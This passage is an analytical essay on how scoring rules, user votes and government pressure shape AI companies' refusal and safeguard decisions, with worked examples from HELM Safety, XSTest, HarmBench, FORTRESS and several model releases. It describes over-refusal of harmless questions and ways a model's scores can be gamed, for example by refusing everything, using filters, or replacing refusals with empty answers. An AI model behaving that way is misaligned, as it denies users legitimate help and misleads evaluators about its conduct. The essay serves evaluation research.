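The last item penalises only refusals that OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour don't justify. In principle, this encourages companies to target refusals more accurately rather than loosen safeguards, although OpenAI writes the rules and its own model applies them. The third item also discourages a model from replacing a refusal with a personal opinion, which a forced-choice quiz encourages.

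OpenAI designed the test for training as well as evaluation, so it could directly affect how often ChatGPT refuses. But the company found that political refusals were already rare and that the remaining bias was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage and amplified language. GPT-5's overall bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and refusing less often could do little to lower them further.

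Anthropic's test also measures refusals, along with even-handedness and whether replies acknowledge opposing perspectives. It compares a model's replies to pairs of prompts from opposite sides of an issue. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic checked its Claude graders against GPT-5 on 250 prompts. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4's even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and disputed. Claude marked such pairs down because one side had received no real help.

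This disagreement affects what a company gains by reducing refusals. A developer could train a model to replace "I can't discuss that" with a polite but empty paragraph. The refusal rate would fall, and a lenient grader might also score the model higher for even-handedness, but users would be no better informed.

*Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (Axios, 2025) quotes Meta as saying that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to below 2% in Llama 4. Meta's motive is disputed. Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the effort "a pretty blatant ideological play" to win over the Trump administration. If she is right, politics influenced Meta's decision more than leaderboards did.

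The developer of the open model Hermes 4 went further and built a test that mostly rewards compliance. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. A model scores higher by refusing less, except in three categories, including human trafficking and self-harm, where refusals earn credit. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 15.4 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 11.3 for GPT-5. In the other 29 categories, a model gains by answering whether or not the refusal was justified, so the test rewards loosening directly. (Its developer calls it RefusalBench, but it is unrelated to the protein-design test of that name.)

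These examples support Weidener and colleagues' observation that AI companies now compete openly on over-refusal. They don't show that outside evaluators caused this, since the companies designed the tests themselves.

### How users respond to refusals

Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A refusal would probably lose to most answers. Suppose a model wins half its contests when it answers, but refuses 4% of prompts and loses all of those votes. Its win rate would fall from 50% to 48%, a drop of about 14 points on the scale used for chess ratings. Someone with a harmless question also has little reason to vote for a refusal, even if the same safeguard stops other people from doing harm.

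An experiment on user satisfaction gives some support for this assumption. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers), and least satisfied with refusals. The refusals did not significantly affect satisfaction with the other replies.

When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but overall satisfaction remained slightly below that of people who saw no refusals. The study measured satisfaction, not votes or purchases, and people may judge an AI that is "unable to answer" differently from one that declines for safety reasons.

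Earlier user studies summarised in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found that people generally prefer refusals that include an explanation and suggest alternatives. A company can therefore annoy users less without loosening its safeguards. But a knowledge evaluation that counts refusals as failures gives a helpful refusal the same score as an abrupt one.

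### What changed Claude's safeguards

Anthropic both tightened and relaxed Claude's safeguards in 2026, so its decisions offer a way to compare pressure from users, benchmarks and government. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model quickly, and promised to narrow them. That promise came before the public complaints and most of the published scores. Anthropic would therefore probably have narrowed the safeguards somewhat anyway, though users or benchmarks may have led it to do so sooner.

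The first major change tightened the safeguards. After the government imposed export controls, Anthropic worked with officials to train a stricter cybersecurity classifier, even though it had found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that had caused concern. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both very strong.

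Here the government's influence is clear. The new classifier targeted the behaviour that had led to the controls, and a company that cared only about benchmark scores would not have voluntarily accepted the ten-point drop that Mercor measured afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say whether the government made the classifier a condition for lifting the controls. OpenAI faced pressure too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 release to vetted partners.

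Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5 with less restrictive safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company said it expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in The Batch, presents the model as an answer to many complaints about Fable 5, including its refusals of harmless science questions, its price and its data retention rule.

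However, Opus 5 was also less dangerous. Anthropic had deliberately not trained it on cybersecurity tasks, and although it found vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos 5, it was much worse at turning them into attacks. A less dangerous model can reasonably have a narrower filter, so the drop in interventions doesn't show that Anthropic became more willing to accept risk.

The effect on benchmark scores could still be large. The blogger Zvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the older safeguards' classifiers triggered on 42% of FrontierBench, a coding test, while Opus 5's triggered on 5%. If each trigger counted as a failure, the highest possible score would rise from 58% to 95%.

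Other benchmarks showed a different pattern. *GlobeBench* recorded 1,309 refusals for Fable 5, 1,044 for Opus 5 and 668 for Fable 5.1, nearly all under cybersecurity restrictions. If each model received the same items, Opus 5 refused only 20% less often than Fable 5. It also refused more often than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic had said Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A company's average may therefore poorly predict how many points its model will lose on a particular test.

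Users had the clearest influence on Fable 5.1. In its September announcement, Anthropic said the model addressed customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The company also said Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that addressing customers' concerns might become a standard part of releasing a model.

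Part of this reduction came from more accurate targeting and part from a change in what Anthropic allowed. Fable 5.1 could now search for software vulnerabilities, although it still couldn't write code to exploit them. Such work had prompted the export controls in June, but by September Anthropic openly permitted much of it because it helps people make software safer. By the old definition, this change loosened the safeguards. Anthropic did not say how much of the 60% reduction came from each source.

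The effect of benchmarks is the hardest to establish. Anthropic doesn't cite benchmark scores in its announcements as a reason for changing the safeguards, but it acknowledged in a note to its Fable 5.1 results that the safeguards' interventions probably lowered scores. Reducing false positives both pleases customers and raises benchmark scores, so the timing of a change can't show which of the two motivated it.

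Anthropic's decisions offer some evidence that benchmark scores weren't the main influence on safeguards. The company kept blocking professional biology research on Fable 5.1, even though the model could then answer only seven of 100 tasks in LatchBio's drug-research test. Instead of lifting the block, it worked with the US government to create a programme that gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 and expanded its access programmes for Mythos.

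### Leaderboards that reward refusal

Safety leaderboards create the opposite incentive. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, averages five tests, with higher scores meaning a safer model. Three of the tests use harmful prompts or attempts to draw out harmful behaviour. A fourth, BBQ, checks for social bias with multiple-choice questions.

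The fifth test, XSTest, is the only one designed to detect over-refusal. Of its 450 prompts, 250 (56%) are harmless questions, such as how to "kill a docker process", which means stopping a program. These harmless prompts make up only about 11% of the overall score.

A model could therefore do fairly well by refusing almost everything. Suppose it scores 0.97 on BBQ and refuses every prompt in the other four tests. It would score 1 on the three tests of harmful prompts and about 0.44 on XSTest, for an average of 0.88. Nobody could use this model, but it would rank above Grok-4 (0.84) and DeepSeek's R1 (0.87) in November 2025 results compiled by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

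The leading models did not get their scores this way. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.98, and scored 0.97 on XSTest, so it can't have refused many of the harmless prompts. But differences between models came mostly from HarmBench, one of the tests of harmful prompts, where scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 on XSTest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 on HarmBench. If Google raised that to GPT-5's 0.98 by making the model more cautious, Gemini could refuse over half of XSTest's harmless prompts before its average fell back to its original level.

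A model can score higher on HarmBench without declining more dangerous requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts, about a quarter of which ask for copyrighted text. Whether a model reproduces such text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, so a company could improve its safety score by blocking quotations from books.

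To test whether one general tendency to refuse could explain the results, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict that fifth. Their best statistical model with a single tendency had an average prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322. A model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and copyright requests cut this to 0.258. Even without the copyright prompts, a model with two tendencies predicted better than a model with one. Two companies' AI models can therefore get the same HarmBench score by refusing different kinds of request.

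FORTRESS, a safety leaderboard from Scale AI, measures harmful compliance and over-refusal separately. But Scale AI ranks models by the harm score and gives the over-refusal score in parentheses, so a company does not directly improve its model's rank by making it refuse fewer harmless prompts.

The leaderboard's treatment of filters strengthens this incentive. According to Scale Labs, a blocked dangerous prompt receives a harm score of zero, the best possible, and a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore earn perfect harm and over-refusal scores. If the model itself refused the harmless prompts, its over-refusal score would get worse. This gives companies a reason to use filters instead of training models to refuse, although the same blocks count as failures in *GlobeBench*.

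Safety tests may put less pressure on companies than knowledge tests do. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review which found that, as of March 2024, developers had used only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks to evaluate leading models. Capability tests were more standardised, so buyers could compare models on them more easily. More developers have published safety results since then. Government pressure can also matter more than either kind of leaderboard, as it did in June 2026.

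### How each scoring rule changes the incentive

A fallback can reduce the reward for loosening safeguards. Let a be the chance that a model would answer a refused question correctly, and f the chance that the fallback would. If refusals count as failures, answering the question raises the expected number of correct answers by a. Under blended scoring, the fallback already contributes f, so the gain is only a − f.

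By the earlier estimates for GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 is about 94% accurate, and Opus 4.8 is about 92% accurate on the refused questions. For every 100 refused questions that Fable 5 began answering, Anthropic would gain about 94 correct answers under the refusals-as-failures rule but only about two under blended scoring. Under blended scoring, a company with a good fallback can therefore keep a strict filter with almost no loss in score. Users benefit too, and Anthropic calls a reply from the fallback "a far better experience" than a refusal.

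This protection is weaker when the fallback performs badly. In Vals AI's SRE Bench results for Fable 5.1, about 16% of the tasks that used a fallback passed, compared with 42% of those Fable 5.1 did alone. If Fable 5.1 could pass the fallback tasks at the same rate as the others, Anthropic would gain about 25 passes for every 100 tasks it stopped diverting to the fallback.

Blended scoring also gives a company less reason to fix a filter that blocks harmless questions by mistake, because those mistakes barely affect the score if a strong fallback answers the questions. The company can also raise its blended score by choosing a stronger fallback, but this is safe only while the fallback remains much less capable of causing harm than the main model. Anthropic justified sending blocked biology questions to Opus 5 on these grounds, saying that Opus 5 could not help a malicious user as much as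 Fable 5.

Dropping refusals from scoring removes most of the pressure to answer, but it can favour one model over others. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, all the refusals that the researchers confirmed by hand came from Llama 3.1, so only that model had some replies left out of the bias scoring.

The table compares the incentives, including those from a rule like AA-Omniscience's that subtracts a point for each wrong answer:

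| Scoring rule | Effect of answering one more refused question | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals-as-failures | Average gain of a | Answer everything |
| Blended | Average gain of a − f | Keep the filter if the fallback is strong |
| Answered-only | Score rises only if the model does better on this question than on the others | Refuse difficult questions |
| Right minus wrong answers | Average gain of 2a − 1 | Answer if more than 50% likely to be right |
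| Safety score from dangerous prompts only | Score falls if the answer is harmful | Refuse everything |
| Separate refusal rates for harmless and dangerous prompts | Over-refusal falls if the prompt is harmless, but safety worsens if it is dangerous | Improve aim |

The last rule works only if evaluators rank models by both rates and count filter blocks on harmless prompts as refusals, and FORTRESS currently does neither.
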